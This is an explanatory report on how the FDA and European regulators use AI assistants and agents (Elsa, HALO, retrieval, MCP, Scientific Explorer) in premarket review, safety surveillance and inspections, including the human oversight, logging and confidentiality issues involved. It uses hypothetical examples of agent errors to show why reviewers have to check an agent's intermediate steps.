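# Agentic AI in drug and device regulation: what regulators use it for and what human oversight they require

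## What drug and device regulators decide, and what an AI agent is

Drug and device regulators are public bodies that decide whether a medicine or medical device may be sold, monitor its safety afterwards, and inspect the places that make and test it. In the United States, the regulator is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which also regulates food, cosmetics and tobacco. In 2025 the FDA began giving all its staff tools based on generative artificial intelligence (AI), software that produces text in response to a request. That December it gave every employee access to "agentic" AI systems, which can plan a task and carry out several steps of it. The agency's decisions have legal force and determine which treatments patients can get, so it matters which tasks these systems perform and how much of the work a person checks.

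### The three kinds of regulatory work

Premarket review, the assessment of a product before it goes on sale, starts when a sponsor (the company or institution behind the product) submits an application. Shapiro and Cato's *5 Open Questions About FDA's AI-Assisted Review Plans* matches each type of application to an FDA center. The Center for Drug Evaluation and Research handles new drug applications, and the Center for Biologics Evaluation and Research handles license applications for biological products such as vaccines, blood products and gene therapies. Devices go to a third center by one of several routes: premarket approval for the riskiest devices, the 510(k) for those that closely resemble one already on the market, and the de novo request for new types of low or moderate risk.

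A team divides the reading. For a new drug, physicians assess the clinical trials, statisticians re-run the sponsor's analyses, toxicologists read the animal studies and chemists examine how the company makes the product. The file can exceed a hundred thousand pages, plus datasets, and reviewers also need the agency's own guidance and the history of its dealings with the sponsor. At a Food and Drug Law Institute conference in May 2026, FDA officials estimated that staff had been spending about half their time gathering such material, according to Skadden's *Report From FDLI Annual Meeting* (2026), a law firm's account of the event. The officials gave this round figure while presenting AI tools that they expected to help with the gathering.

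The reviewers write up their assessments, and a director of the responsible division or office normally signs the decision. The FDA's Commissioner's National Priority Voucher program, which began in June 2025, gives selected products a much quicker review. Critics feared that its review council would let political leaders decide, and the agency then narrowed the council's role in a staff manual. *More FDA leaders are departing* (DiAngelo, Gaffney and Pagliarulo, 2026) reports that the review team's office or division director now makes the final decision in this program too.

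Post-market surveillance is needed because approval rests on trials of limited size and length, and rare or slow harms often appear only when many more people use the product. Manufacturers, clinicians and patients send the FDA reports of adverse events, which are harms that followed the use of a product, whether or not the product caused them. Safety staff search these reports for safety signals, meaning information that suggests a possible new link between a product and a harm. Someone has to assess a signal before the agency changes a label, restricts a product or presses a company to withdraw it.

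FDA investigators inspect factories and sites that ran clinical trials. The agency cannot visit every site every year, so it must decide which ones to inspect. After a visit, the investigators list the violations they observed, the company replies, and the agency may send a warning letter or hold up an approval.

In each of these jobs, the official act follows a lot of searching, comparing and writing. Software can do much of that work and leave the signing to a person. It may still influence the decision, because the director who signs will have read the summaries rather than the hundred thousand pages.

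### Three kinds of tool

Developers train a conventional machine-learning model on past cases whose answers they know, and the model then assigns each new case a number or a category. It does only this one job. A major advantage for regulators is that staff can measure how often the model errs by running it on old cases held back from training. Import screening and the detection of signals in adverse-event reports are typical jobs for such models. National Law Review's *FDA Publishes Update on Use of “Super Intelligence” in Human Foods Program* (2026) lists both among the FDA's intended uses of AI in its foods program, but a listing there does not show what type of model the agency will use.

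An assistant built on a large language model (LLM), which is trained on text and produces text in answer to a prompt, handles a far wider range of requests. Elsa, the FDA's internal AI tool, began as one. At launch, the FDA described it as a tool for reading, writing and summarizing that could condense adverse-event reports, compare product labels and write computer code. The user asks, the model answers, and the user decides what to do next. Many assistants also search a collection of documents before they answer, but that search is a fixed part of producing one reply. A tool that answers any question has no single error rate, and FDA officials at the May 2026 conference acknowledged that answers can vary from one query to the next.

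An AI agent uses the same sort of language model inside a loop. The user states a goal, and the model drafts a plan and generates an instruction for a tool, such as a database query. Ordinary software executes the instruction and adds the result to the model's input, which the model uses to generate the next instruction. The loop runs until the model produces a final output or reaches a limit the developers set. The agent's tools and permissions determine what it can do. An agent with read-only access can at worst produce a bad document, while one with permission to change records or send messages can do damage before anyone reads its output.

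In its release of 1 December 2025, the FDA defined agentic AI as "advanced artificial intelligence systems" that are "designed to achieve specific goals by planning, reasoning, and executing multi-step actions". The agency said these systems contain built-in guidelines, including human oversight, "to ensure reliable outcomes".

The first half of this definition is close to common usage. The second half is better read as a promise about the FDA's systems than as part of what makes something an agent, because an unsupervised agent is still an agent. The term "multi-step" is also ambiguous. In the same release the FDA spoke of staff creating "more complex AI workflows", and a workflow can be a sequence that an employee fixed in advance, such as summarizing a document and then putting the summary into a template. That sequence has several steps, but the model does no planning. The useful test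 is who chooses the next step. If the employee chose it beforehand, the tool is a chain of assistant requests, whatever its label, and its behavior is much easier to predict.

To see the difference, suppose the FDA received 200 adverse-event reports on a drug last month, and a safety reviewer wants to know whether they describe any harm that the label does not mention.

With conventional machine learning, the reviewer runs the reports through a model that colleagues trained to recognize serious liver injury, and the model gives each report a score between 0 and 1. She reads the 14 reports that score above 0.8 and compares them with the label herself. The model saves her from reading the other 186, but it has no information about the label and will not flag a kidney problem.

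With an LLM assistant, she uploads the 200 reports and the label and asks it to list harms that the label omits. The reply lists pancreatitis, an inflammation of the pancreas, and cites three reports. She opens those three and confirms that they mention it. To check whether older reports mention it too, she has to find them and ask again.

With an agent, she types the question and asks for a draft memo. The agent queries the report database and gets 200 results. Twelve of them form six pairs with the same patient age, date and event, so the agent checks for duplicates and is left with 194 reports. It then retrieves the label from an archive and compares it with the reports. Three reports mention pancreatitis, which is not on the label, so the agent also searches the previous two years, though the reviewer did not request this. It finds eleven more cases and cites all fourteen in the memo.

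This is the most useful of the three results, if it is right. But suppose the archive returned last year's label, and the company has since added pancreatitis to the current one. The fourteen cases are real and every citation leads to a real report, but the conclusion is false. A reviewer who checks the citations will not find the error. She has to check which version of the label the agent retrieved, whereas in the assistant's version of the task she chose and uploaded the label herself. Checking an agent therefore means checking its intermediate steps as well as its answer, which is possible only if the system records them.

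### How the FDA's tools arrived

Elsa grew out of CDER GPT, a program the drug center had developed for itself, according to Tala Fakhouri, a former FDA official for AI policy who spoke to PharmaVoice in July 2026. The FDA announced the agency-wide effort on 8 May 2025, according to McDermott Will & Emery's *FDA teases faster approval times with new agency-wide AI tool*. That day the agency reported that it had completed its first pilot of generative AI with scientific reviewers, and Commissioner Marty Makary told all centers to adopt the technology by 30 June. The announcement offered little evidence. A deputy director in the drug center said he could now do in minutes review tasks that used to take three days, but the agency did not give the number of participants or an error rate.

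Elsa followed on 2 June 2025. *FDA launches agency-wide AI tool ‘Elsa’ ahead of schedule* (Al-Faruque, 2025) reported the launch that day, and *AI At The FDA* (Chew, Hauke and Snyder, 2026) gives the same date. The FDA's own releases disagree about the month. In December 2025 the agency dated the deployment to May, but in May 2026 it dated the first version to June 2025. The May date probably reflects the earlier announcement of the rollout.

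The FDA released agentic tools to all staff on 1 December 2025 and made their use voluntary. It said the tools would assist with meeting management, premarket review, the validation of reviews, post-market surveillance, inspections and administrative work. The agency drew up this list on the day it released the tools, so the list describes intended uses rather than results. It also invited staff to build agents in a two-month challenge and show them at an internal event in January 2026.

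The FDA (2026) announced Elsa 4.0 on 6 May 2026. The new version let staff create custom agents, generate documents, analyze numerical data and search the web through a controlled channel. On the same day, the agency presented HALO (Harmonized AI & Lifecycle Operations for Data), a platform that joins more than 40 sources of application and submission data. The agency had begun connecting Elsa to HALO so that employees could query the data without uploading files to each chat.

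Within two weeks, the two men most closely identified with these projects had gone. On 12 May, President Trump confirmed Makary's departure and named Kyle Diamantas, the deputy commissioner for food, as acting commissioner (Al-Faruque, 2026, *Trump confirms Makary is out at FDA*). A few days later, news broke that the chief AI officer, Jeremy Walsh, was leaving. Sridhar Mantha, the acting chief information officer, who had coordinated the 2025 rollout with Walsh, had also left by July. DiAngelo and colleagues point out that Makary launched most of his initiatives by press release, without formal rules or dedicated funds, and that projects that depend on particular people tend to be less durable. Fakhouri thought the FDA might return to separate AI efforts in each center. Diamantas said that AI remained a top priority.

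The top position in the FDA's AI program stayed vacant until 8 September 2026, when the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), the FDA's parent department, selected Jared Seehafer as the agency's first deputy commissioner for technology and artificial intelligence. HHS asked him to set strategy and priorities across the whole agency, which makes the return to separate efforts that Fakhouri had feared less likely.

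Executive Order 14434, which Trump issued on 29 September 2026, directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI". The FDA (2026) adopted the new label for its public documents on 16 November. The order uses the existing statutory definition of artificial intelligence, so the new label does not imply greater capability. Statutes and older FDA documents keep the old term, so both terms are used for the same tools.

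On Monday 30 November, Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. announced another leadership change, saying Sara Brenner would become acting commissioner (Gardner, 2026, *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as ‘acting’ commissioner*). She had held the same post in early 2025. Diamantas's resignation takes effect on 4 December (BioSpace, *Sara Brenner to lead FDA again as Diamantas prepares to step down*).

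### What staff mostly do with the tools

The adoption figures are large but are weak evidence of how much regulators use agents. According to the FDA's internal data, more than 70% of its staff had voluntarily used Elsa by December 2025, but at that date the figure can only cover use of the assistant, not agents. The number of AI uses that the FDA reports to its parent department rose by 148% between fiscal years 2024 and 2025, according to the Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank. Fierce Healthcare's *AI use is surging across HHS* includes the center's caution that part of the rise across the department may come from new reporting requirements. The inventory also counts kinds of use rather than users, so a tool that two people tried once counts as much as one that a thousand people use every day.

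Accounts of the work are more modest than the announcements. The officials Skadden heard in May 2026 spoke mainly of consolidating information, reviewing literature, drafting and summarizing, and one described an inspection driven entirely by AI as theoretical. That same month, Clinical Research News' *Insider Views on the FDA’s Evolving Relationship with AI* (2026) still described Elsa as a "generative AI chatbot", with tools for particular roles yet to come. In July, Fakhouri gave the examples of summarizing industry comments on a proposal and producing a history of a product's regulatory submissions, and she did not believe that the FDA used the technology for final decisions. In November, the agency described the role of SI in reviews, inspections and investigations as "assistive".

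Most documented use is therefore search, summary and drafting, which is the work of an assistant, even where the product can also run agents. Because the name Elsa now covers both assistant and agents, the following sections identify which of the three kinds each tool is.

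## How the FDA's AI tools are built and connected to its data

The software has to find the right documents and pass them to a language model, whether an employee asks Elsa for a summary or gives an agent a longer task. FDA officials have named the main components that do this. They have said less about how the components work together, but most systems of this type follow a similar sequence.

### One request, step by step

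Suppose a reviewer in the drug center wants to know what the FDA has told a company about the dose of its diabetes drug since the first trials began. She can type the question into Elsa or open a custom agent that a colleague made for compiling such histories. In commercial products with this feature, a custom agent is a saved set of instructions with a list of the documents and tools the model may use. The software sends the model those instructions along with her question.

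The model cannot answer from its training alone. A senior FDA official told RAPS (2025), a professional society that publishes regulatory news, that the model behind Elsa at launch was trained only on public data up to April 2024, which would not include the FDA's letters to the company. Elsa therefore uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software fetches relevant passages from a chosen collection and the model bases its answer on them. Fakhouri told PharmaVoice that the agency added RAG to reduce hallucinations (false statements or invented sources) by confining the model to databases of trusted information for each center.

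Chew and Yang (2026), in *FDA's Elsa AI Switches From Claude To Gemini*, list embedding models and vector databases among Elsa's parts. In systems with these parts, software first cuts every document into passages. The embedding model converts each passage into a vector, a list of numbers, in such a way that passages with similar meanings get similar vectors. The vector database stores them. When the reviewer asks her question, the embedding model converts that into a vector too, and the database scores every passage against it, often by cosine similarity:

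similarity(q, d) = (q · d) / (|q| |d|)

Here q is the question's vector and d is the passage's vector. The top of the fraction is the sum of the products of their matching entries, and the bottom is the product of their lengths. A score of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction, and a score near 0 means the texts have little in common. If the software keeps the ten highest-scoring passages, the model receives only those ten from the file.

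This method can find a passage about "the 10 mg arm" of a trial even if the passage never uses the word "dose". But the score measures only how closely a passage resembles the query, so the minutes of a meeting may score as high as a later letter that corrected them. If the system uses only the top ten passages and the correction ranks eleventh, an answer can be faithful to all ten and still be wrong.

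The software then combines the instructions, the question and the passages into one input, and the model generates an answer that refers to the passages. The instructions are to use only the passages, but the model can still produce statements from its training, so RAG makes fabricated statements less common but doesn't eliminate them.

If the passages mention a 2024 meeting but do not include its minutes, an agent, unlike an assistant, can generate a request to the database that holds them. According to Skadden, Mantha said at the May 2026 conference that the FDA uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP) for such connections. MCP is an open standard for connecting models to data sources and tools, published by the AI company Anthropic in 2024. Each source has a small program, called a server, that lists the operations it offers, such as "find minutes by application number", and the inputs each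 one needs. The model generates a request in the required format, and the server runs the query and returns the result.

The standard saves a lot of work because developers might otherwise have to write a separate connector for every pairing of an application with a data source. Three applications and 40 sources would then need 120 connectors, rather than the three clients and 40 servers they need under the standard. The connectors also do not depend on a particular model, which matters because the FDA has had to change models.

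Finally, the reviewer receives a reply or a draft document. The system should log her question, the agent's instructions, the model version, every passage and tool result, and the output. Mantha said that MCP lets the FDA combine information from specific datasets with full traceability, and Skadden describes the benefit as an audit trail that makes unverifiable outputs less likely.

The claim is plausible because each request to a tool passes through the software as a structured message that the FDA can save. But MCP alone does not ensure that anyone saves these messages, and Skadden's account does not cover what the FDA's logs contain or who can read them. Even a complete log shows only where a passage came from. The reviewer still has to judge whether the passage supports the sentence that cites it and whether the search missed a better passage.

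### What Elsa 4.0 and HALO changed

In its first months, Elsa could do little of this with application files, and staff who wanted to ask about an application had to upload it to the chat. NOTUS's *‘They Have To Figure Out If They Can Trust The Software’*, a news report from the summer of 2025, quotes an FDA reviewer saying that the tool had no access to agency files because of concerns about patient privacy, and that it did not connect the agency's centers. Elsa used Anthropic's Claude model at the time, and the reviewer added that the FDA did not want Anthropic's engineers to see the files. Fakhouri's description of databases for each center seems to conflict with the reviewer's account, but those databases may have held guidance documents rather than applications, or the agency may have added them later.

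HALO, the FDA's joint platform for application and submission data, was meant to end the need to upload data to Elsa. "Elsa sits on top of our data," Walsh said in the FDA release of 6 May 2026. But the integration had only begun, and he expected Elsa to become the main way into the FDA's systems "soon". The release is evidence that the connection existed in May, but not that every reviewer could query every source.

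Because of the connection, the reviewer with the dosing question no longer has to collect years of correspondence before she can start. The retrieval software now selects the documents, so she has to look at the sources afterwards to learn what the answer is based on.

Skadden reports that in May 2026 HALO did not include outside data such as electronic health records. *FDA AI tool Elsa 4.0 and HALO unveiled*, an analysis by the law firm Hogan Lovells, reports officials' assurance that other agencies and outside parties cannot get HALO's data or Elsa's outputs unless a statute explicitly allows it.

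Some of the new functions in Elsa 4.0 help it retrieve information. It can convert scanned pages into searchable text, which makes old paper files searchable, though any misread digits will enter the system too. The FDA also improved the search of large document collections. Besides generating documents and analyzing numbers, Elsa can now draw charts and take dictation. Custom agents are the addition most likely to make Elsa agentic in the strict sense, but the FDA did not specify in its release whether the model chooses its own next step or follows a saved sequence.

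The FDA also offered web search in Elsa 4.0 while stating that Elsa "is not connected to the internet". Both can be true if a separate service sits between the model and the web. That service might run a live search and return the text of the pages, or keep a stored copy of selected pages and update it periodically. The agency's phrase "refreshed secure web data" fits a stored copy slightly better, but the release did not explain the mechanism. The difference matters to sponsors because a live search may send words from the reviewer's query outside the FDA's environment, and those words could include the code name of an unannounced drug. A stored copy avoids this but may be out of date.

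### Which models have powered Elsa

The consulting firm Deloitte built Elsa, according to Chew and Yang. The tool first ran on Anthropic's Claude. On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after a dispute unrelated to Elsa's performance. According to PBS's *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech*, Anthropic wanted assurances that the Pentagon would not use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons, and the two sides failed to agree.

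On 2 March, HHS cut off its employees' direct access to Claude. According to NOTUS's *HHS Tells Employees to Stop Using Anthropic’s Claude*, an FDA employee could still reach Claude through Elsa just after the notice arrived. But a banner on an internal FDA website said that Google's Gemini was already available in Elsa and would become its primary model. According to Fierce Biotech's *HHS bans Claude AI tool as Trump seeks full government blacklisting*, an HHS spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI's ChatGPT also remained available to the department's staff, but Chew and Yang found no public sign that the FDA had built it into Elsa. The agency did not name a model when it announced Elsa 4.0 in May, though Gemini was probably the main one by then.

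This change may also explain why the FDA has described Elsa's hosting differently over time. At the launch in June 2025, the FDA referred to a high-security "GovCloud" environment, which Axios' *FDA launches agencywide AI tool* (2025) identified as Amazon Web Services' cloud for sensitive government data. The agency used the same term in December 2025. In May 2026, it said Elsa was in a Google Cloud environment that meets FedRAMP High, the strictest level of the federal security program for cloud services. Google offers Gemini mainly through its own cloud, and Chew and Yang had warned in March that the new model might force a move. In its May release, the FDA gave no reason for the different description, so the link to the model change is an inference.

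Chew and Yang (2026), in *Elsa's AI Model Migration*, argue that developers had tuned every part of Elsa to Claude, so changing the model should mean re-engineering and revalidating the whole system. They advise companies that submit applications, and the FDA has not confirmed their account of the design. RAG systems usually need less rework than that, because the model that writes the answers and the embedding model that finds the passages are separate programs, and the agency could replace one and keep the other. If it replaced the embedding model, it would have to convert every stored passage again, because vectors from different embedding models are not comparable, and then check that known questions still retrieved the right passages.

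Even if the retrieval stayed the same, the FDA would have to test whether the new model keeps to the retrieved passages, cites the right ones and reports when they contain no answer. Saved prompts and custom agents need their own tests, since an instruction that worked well with Claude may work badly with Gemini. Testers also have to check the requests that agents send to tools, because a model that enters the wrong application number will get back a genuine record about the wrong product.

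Other checks concern the provider. Chew and Yang point out that providers differ in how long they keep prompts and who can read them. Automated abuse detection can also generate data about a query even when the provider does not store the text. They also warn that the file for a review under way during the switch may contain conflicting analyses from the two models.

Users also have to adapt when the model changes. The FDA employee who spoke to NOTUS had found Claude Sonnet 4.5 by far the most useful of the available tools for study reviews and statistical programming, and doubted that Gemini could replace it. The employee said the agency had spent a year training reviewers to write prompts, and that the switch would "basically wipe out 18 months of efforts". This is one anonymous person's judgment, made before the employee had seen how the new version would perform.

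The FDA's REN Bench could provide better evidence. Skadden describes it, in one sentence, as an automated framework for validating language models' outputs against the FDA's own datasets. Such frameworks usually give a model questions with known answers and calculate how often it gets them right. The agency could put the same questions to Claude and Gemini and compare the results before switching. Skadden doesn't give the number of questions, the pass mark or any results, or say whether the FDA ran REN Bench when it changed models. A good score on fixed questions would also be weak evidence about an agent, because an agent's later steps depend on what it found in earlier ones.

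### Keeping one sponsor's secrets out of another's review

Applications contain manufacturing methods, unpublished trial results and other information that competitors want. The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose such information without legal authority. The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act also forbids people to reveal trade secrets obtained under that law or use them for their own advantage, but it allows disclosure to officials within HHS. These provisions mainly keep secrets inside the government. They do not stop an FDA reviewer from reading two companies' files, which a reviewer who specializes in one disease may need to do.

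Other rules determine which data can support an approval. Hogan Lovells' *FDA says Agentic AI is used for premarket reviews, inspections, and more* explains that sponsors have limited authority to rely on data they do not own unless they have the owner's permission, called a right of reference. The FDA's authority to let such data inform a later application is also limited. Skadden states the rule more absolutely, saying that the agency may not look at one sponsor's application to inform its review of another's. The law makes exceptions, such as letting a generic drug maker rely on the FDA's earlier finding that the original drug is safe and effective, but a company with a competing new drug has no general right to benefit from its rival's confidential file.

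An AI tool could break this rule by accident. Suppose companies A and B are developing similar drugs, and A's file describes a secret purification step that removes a toxic impurity. A reviewer working on B's drug asks Elsa how manufacturers can control that impurity. If the search covers both files, A's passage may well get the highest score because it answers the question so well. The model's answer recommends the step. The reviewer assumes the step is common knowledge and asks whether B has considered it, which reveals A's secret to B.

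The FDA has promised that Elsa does not train on staff's inputs or on data from regulated companies, and in this example it has kept the promise. Training changes a model's internal numbers, so what the model learns could affect its answers to every later user. Retrieval copies text into the input for a single request without changing those numbers, so a ban on training does not limit which text the software may copy. Chew and Yang add that the ban is an agency policy rather than a technical feature of Claude, so the FDA has to check the relevant settings again whenever it changes provider.

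Hogan Lovells asked whether Elsa would have to "forget" one sponsor's data before working on another's application. If the model has not trained on the data, it retains nothing after the request ends, but the software around it may keep chat histories, logs and the documents attached to a custom agent. If another FDA employee reuses an agent that still has one sponsor's documents attached, that data could enter the review of another sponsor's drug.

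Preventing this requires access controls that remove forbidden passages before the search ranks them. *FDA officials discuss new AI tool HALO, other applications of AI* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that Mantha told the May conference that HALO's data is "compartmentalized and segmented by center". But he also said that the platform "aggregates the data across all the centers". Skadden describes "tenant-and-persona" tools that control access across centers. In such software, a tenant is normally an organization's separate partition, here presumably a center's, and a persona is a user's role.

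Such controls could stop a device reviewer from searching drug applications. They might not help in the example, because the drug center handles both A's and B's applications and the same reviewer may have good reason to open either. It would help to tie the limit to the task, so that a search for B's review covers B's file and public documents but no other sponsor's confidential data. In their public descriptions, officials mention centers and roles but do not make clear whether HALO also has task-based limits.

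Skadden observes that some of the old separation between companies' files existed only because the older systems were clunky. A reviewer once had to open company A's file deliberately, but a broad question to a connected tool might now be enough to retrieve a passage from it. If that happened during company B's review, a good log would let an auditor find the passage, but only afterwards, and Skadden warns that company A might never learn of it. Neither Skadden nor Hogan Lovells reports an actual case of this.

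### How many employees use the tools

The FDA's figures suggest that use has grown quickly, but they don't all measure the same thing. Walsh said that about 1% of staff regularly used generative AI in early 2025 and more than 80% did in April 2026, according to The Decoder's *FDA bets on AI and cloud monitoring for clinical trials*. These percentages are for generative AI in general, so they could include use of the ChatGPT and Claude accounts that HHS provided separately from Elsa.

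The December 2025 figure of more than 70% is for Elsa alone. The FDA did not define "used", so the figure may include people who tried the tool only once. Hogan Lovells notes that the device and biologics centers had the highest rates. The 70% and 80% figures measure different things, so the gap between them is not evidence that Elsa gained users over the winter.

In April 2026, Health Secretary Kennedy gave an even higher figure, telling a House committee that more than 90% of FDA reviewers were using AI tools to speed up drug approvals. Reviewers are only part of the staff, so his figure could be consistent with Walsh's. All these figures come from the officials responsible for the program, and none measures how often the tools' output ends up in an official document.

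## Premarket review: reading, checking and summarising applications

The tools matter most where their output informs a decision to approve or refuse a product. Applications for drugs, biological products and devices go through similar stages. Staff check that the application is complete, look up how the agency handled similar products, verify the studies, ask the sponsor questions and write up their assessment.

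### Completeness and triage

The FDA has 60 days to decide whether a new drug application is complete enough to review. Ordinary software can do part of this kind of check. For example, eSTAR, the electronic form for 510(k) device submissions, flags required fields that are still empty. A language model can also check the text inside a section. It could report that a section headed "carcinogenicity" contains a study plan but no results.

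FDA reviewers are piloting more ambitious systems, which Hogan Lovells' *How FDA itself is using AI* describes as scanning thousands of pages for particular content, contradictions and data that need an expert's attention. Citizen Portal's *FDA outlines AI governance* (2026) also lists submission triage among the pilots that officials presented at an FDA meeting in February 2026. Citizen Portal used AI to write this summary and warns that it may contain errors, so it would be weak evidence alone, but both accounts describe triage as a pilot. Neither suggests that the model chooses its own next step, and an assistant or a fixed workflow can scan a file for a set list of problems.

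Triage can influence a review even though it decides nothing. Experts will look early and closely at the sections the software flags, and the others get whatever time is left. The law firm Hogan Lovells tells sponsors to expect staff to query their meeting packages, the documents a company sends before it meets the agency, instead of reading them from front to back. If this prediction is right, reviewers will make fewer accidental discoveries. Someone who reads a whole package may notice a footnote about a new manufacturing site that a query about the dose would probably miss.

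### Finding precedents

Reviewers try to treat similar products alike, so they need to know what the agency told earlier sponsors and why. The submission histories that Fakhouri mentioned serve this purpose. In BioPharma Dive's *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* (2026), she names the Office of New Drugs as an office that could ask Elsa for such a history. An assistant with retrieval can compile one, and a custom agent could too, although the FDA gave no example of such an agent when it announced the feature.

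Precedents are especially important for the 510(k), which depends on a comparison with an earlier device. A tool that found the closest earlier devices would help the reviewer judge whether the company chose a fair comparison. Public accounts of the FDA's pilots do not mention such a tool. They cover devices less than drugs, even though the device center has one of the highest rates of Elsa use.

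The best-documented search tool comes from the European Medicines Agency (EMA), which evaluates medicines for the European Union together with national authorities, whose experts do much of the assessment. A company can ask EMA for scientific advice, for example on whether a planned trial could support approval, and EMA replies in a letter. EMA's *Scientific Explorer* (2026), a set of answers to common questions, describes a search engine for these letters. EMA launched it on 4 March 2024 with letters on human medicines and later added those on veterinary medicines. It now also covers the public assessment reports that EMA issues when it first evaluates a human medicine for authorization. Members of EMA's scientific committees and staff of EMA or a national authority may use it if they have access to IRIS, the platform that handles the advice data.

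EMA runs the language model before anyone searches. It uses the same tested prompts on every letter to extract particular facts, such as the type of trial under discussion, and stores the answers by category. Assessors can then search the categories as well as the full text, and open the letters they find. The model does not plan anything, and EMA emphasizes that no AI-generated text enters the procedure, so Scientific Explorer is an operational tool but not an agent. It is less clear how widely assessors use it. In March 2026, two years after the launch, EMA still wrote that those who work on scientific advice were "starting to use" it.

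To measure accuracy, EMA and national experts extracted the same facts by hand from a set of documents and compared the results. They calculated precision, the share of the model's extractions that were correct, and recall, the share of the facts in the documents that the model found. The F1 score combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose the experts find 100 facts and the model extracts 95, of which 90 are right. Precision is 90/95, or about 0.95, recall is 90/100, or 0.90, and F1 is about 0.92. EMA reports F1 scores between 0.89 and 0.94.

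These are good scores, but they combine errors with very different consequences. The assessor will notice a wrong trial type when she opens the letter, but if the model extracts nothing, the letter may never appear in her results and she will not know she missed a precedent. EMA also reworded its prompts to improve the scores and does not state whether it then tested them on fresh documents. If it did not, the scores probably overstate accuracy on new letters. They also measure only extraction, and a search can still rank the most relevant precedent too low. Even so, EMA has published a method and a result, which is more than the FDA did for its 2025 reviewer pilot.

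Sweden's Medical Products Agency offers regulators across the EU a web-based suite of six AI applications called AI@MPA. According to EMA's *2025 AI Observatory report* (2026), several of the tools help assessors find relevant guidelines and earlier assessment reports. In 2025 the Swedish agency added REGULUS (Regulatory universal support), which uses generative AI to process documents and answer regulatory questions. REGULUS is probably the closest European counterpart to Elsa, and EMA does not describe it as an agent. The agency also added PACKSIM, which searches for similar drug packages, presumably to catch look-alikes that could cause mix-ups. EMA gives no accuracy figures for either tool.

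### Summaries and shared prompts

The FDA's most established use of AI in reviews is summarizing, which Elsa has offered since its launch. Reviewers use Elsa as an assistant, uploading or retrieving a study report and asking for a shorter version.

The quality of a summary depends heavily on the prompt. "Summarize this study" may produce a fluent paragraph that omits how many patients dropped out. A better prompt specifies the main outcome, the result with its margin of error and the number of dropouts in each group, with a page number for every figure. Reviewers who write their own prompts may get different accounts of the same trial.

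The FDA's cancer staff have been piloting a shared prompt library, according to Citizen Portal. In a related pilot, they have used AI on pediatric study plans, which set out how a company will test a drug in children. Experienced users run the prompts on plans the agency has already reviewed and compare the output with those reviews. Staff also use AI on new plans alongside the normal review.

This is the most careful design in the public accounts of the FDA's review pilots. Testers can compare the output with a finished review, and the parallel review limits the harm if the AI misses a problem. But the finished review is an imperfect standard, because a prompt that reproduces its conclusions may also reproduce its oversights. Citizen Portal's summary doesn't include any results.

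In workshops with national authorities, EMA collected 61 possible uses of AI, which are ideas to develop rather than working tools. It plans to create a collection of tested prompts for the uses that involve drafting, summarising, validation and quality assurance. It has also agreed to pilot a "Prompt Community" across the network.

### Literature, toxicology and drug modeling

Steven Musser, the FDA's associate commissioner for human food research, told the May 2026 conference that agency scientists are using AI to help assess from the literature how toxic substances are. His examples probably come from food safety, but toxicologists who review drugs also have to assess toxicity from published studies as well as the sponsor's own.

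The main limitation Musser described is that a tool may count studies without assessing their quality. In his example, reported by Skadden, it may find that 100 papers conclude a substance is dangerous and three conclude it is not. That count could be badly misleading, because many of the 100 papers might repeat the result of one small experiment, while the three might be large studies with realistic doses. A reviewer could ask the tool for a table of each study's dose, number of animals and control group, and weigh the evidence herself. The tool can still get an entry wrong, but she can check it against the paper.

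Sweden's SCHEMA tool helps assessors find known drugs that are structurally similar to a new small molecule and look up their safety data. It takes chemical structures written as text in a notation called SMILES and converts each one into a vector, much as Elsa's retrieval system does with passages. Inferring a molecule's safety from similar molecules is known as read-across. Read-across can suggest risks to look for, such as liver damage, but a small change in structure sometimes makes a harmless molecule toxic, so a similar drug's good safety record does not establish that the new one is safe.

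The clearest prospect for agentic software in drug review is in clinical pharmacology, where reviewers model how the body absorbs and removes a drug to check the proposed dose. PumasAI's *FDA Renews and Expands its Pumas Software Licenses* announces that FDA scientists may use its modeling platform for regulatory review, under a license term that began on 1 October 2026. They also get access to new releases, including Pumas 2.9, which has built-in AI agents. A coding agent could write a model, run it, read the error message and correct the code, which fits the strict definition of an agent. But the announcement comes from the vendor and describes version 2.9 as still in development, so it is evidence that the FDA may soon have such an agent, not that a reviewer has relied on one.

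### Checking a summary against its tables

A sponsor reports the same result as a sentence in the safety summary, a table in the study report and individual patient records in the dataset. The figures should agree, but checking them by hand is slow. The contradiction-scanning pilots come closest to this task, but the FDA has not described an agent that performs it, so the following example is hypothetical.

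A company applies for approval of a blood-pressure drug that it gave to 400 patients, while another 400 took a placebo. The reviewer asks an agent to check every adverse-event count in the safety summary against the study report, and to use the dataset to investigate any difference. The agent takes five steps:

1. It retrieves the summary and extracts 62 statements that contain a count, recording the page, event, treatment group and number for each.
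2. It finds the table that each statement cites and reads the matching cell.
3. It runs a short program that compares the numbers and recalculates the percentages. A program is safer here because language models sometimes make arithmetic mistakes.
4. Fifty-nine statements match. For the other three, the agent queries the dataset for the patients on the drug who had the event.
5. It writes a report on the differences and drafts a question to the sponsor.

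The report includes these lines for the 400 patients on the drug:

| Event | Safety summary | Study report table | Dataset query | Agent's conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headache | 40 (10.0%) | 40 (10.0%) | Not run | Match |
| Nausea | 18 (5.4%) | 18 (4.5%) | 18 patients | Wrong percentage in the summary |
| Dizziness | 24 (6.0%) | 31 | 24 patients, 31 events | No error: the table cell counts events |
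| Fainting | 5 (1.3%) | 9 (2.3%) | 9 patients | Summary omits 4 patients: ask the sponsor |

An agent suits this task better than a fixed workflow because the next step depends on what the agent has found. The fainting result looks serious because both the table and the dataset contradict the summary. To confirm it, the reviewer has to open the relevant page of the summary, the table with its footnotes, and the query with the nine patient records it returned.

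According to the footnote, the table counts events up to 30 days after the last dose, whereas the summary counts only events during treatment. Four of the nine patients fainted after they had stopped taking the drug. The agent's query had no cut-off date, so it used the same definition as the table and did not independently confirm the count. When the reviewer adds a cut-off at the end of treatment, the query returns five patients. By sending the draft question, the reviewer would have wrongly accused the company of leaving out cases. A better question is whether stopping the drug suddenly makes patients faint.

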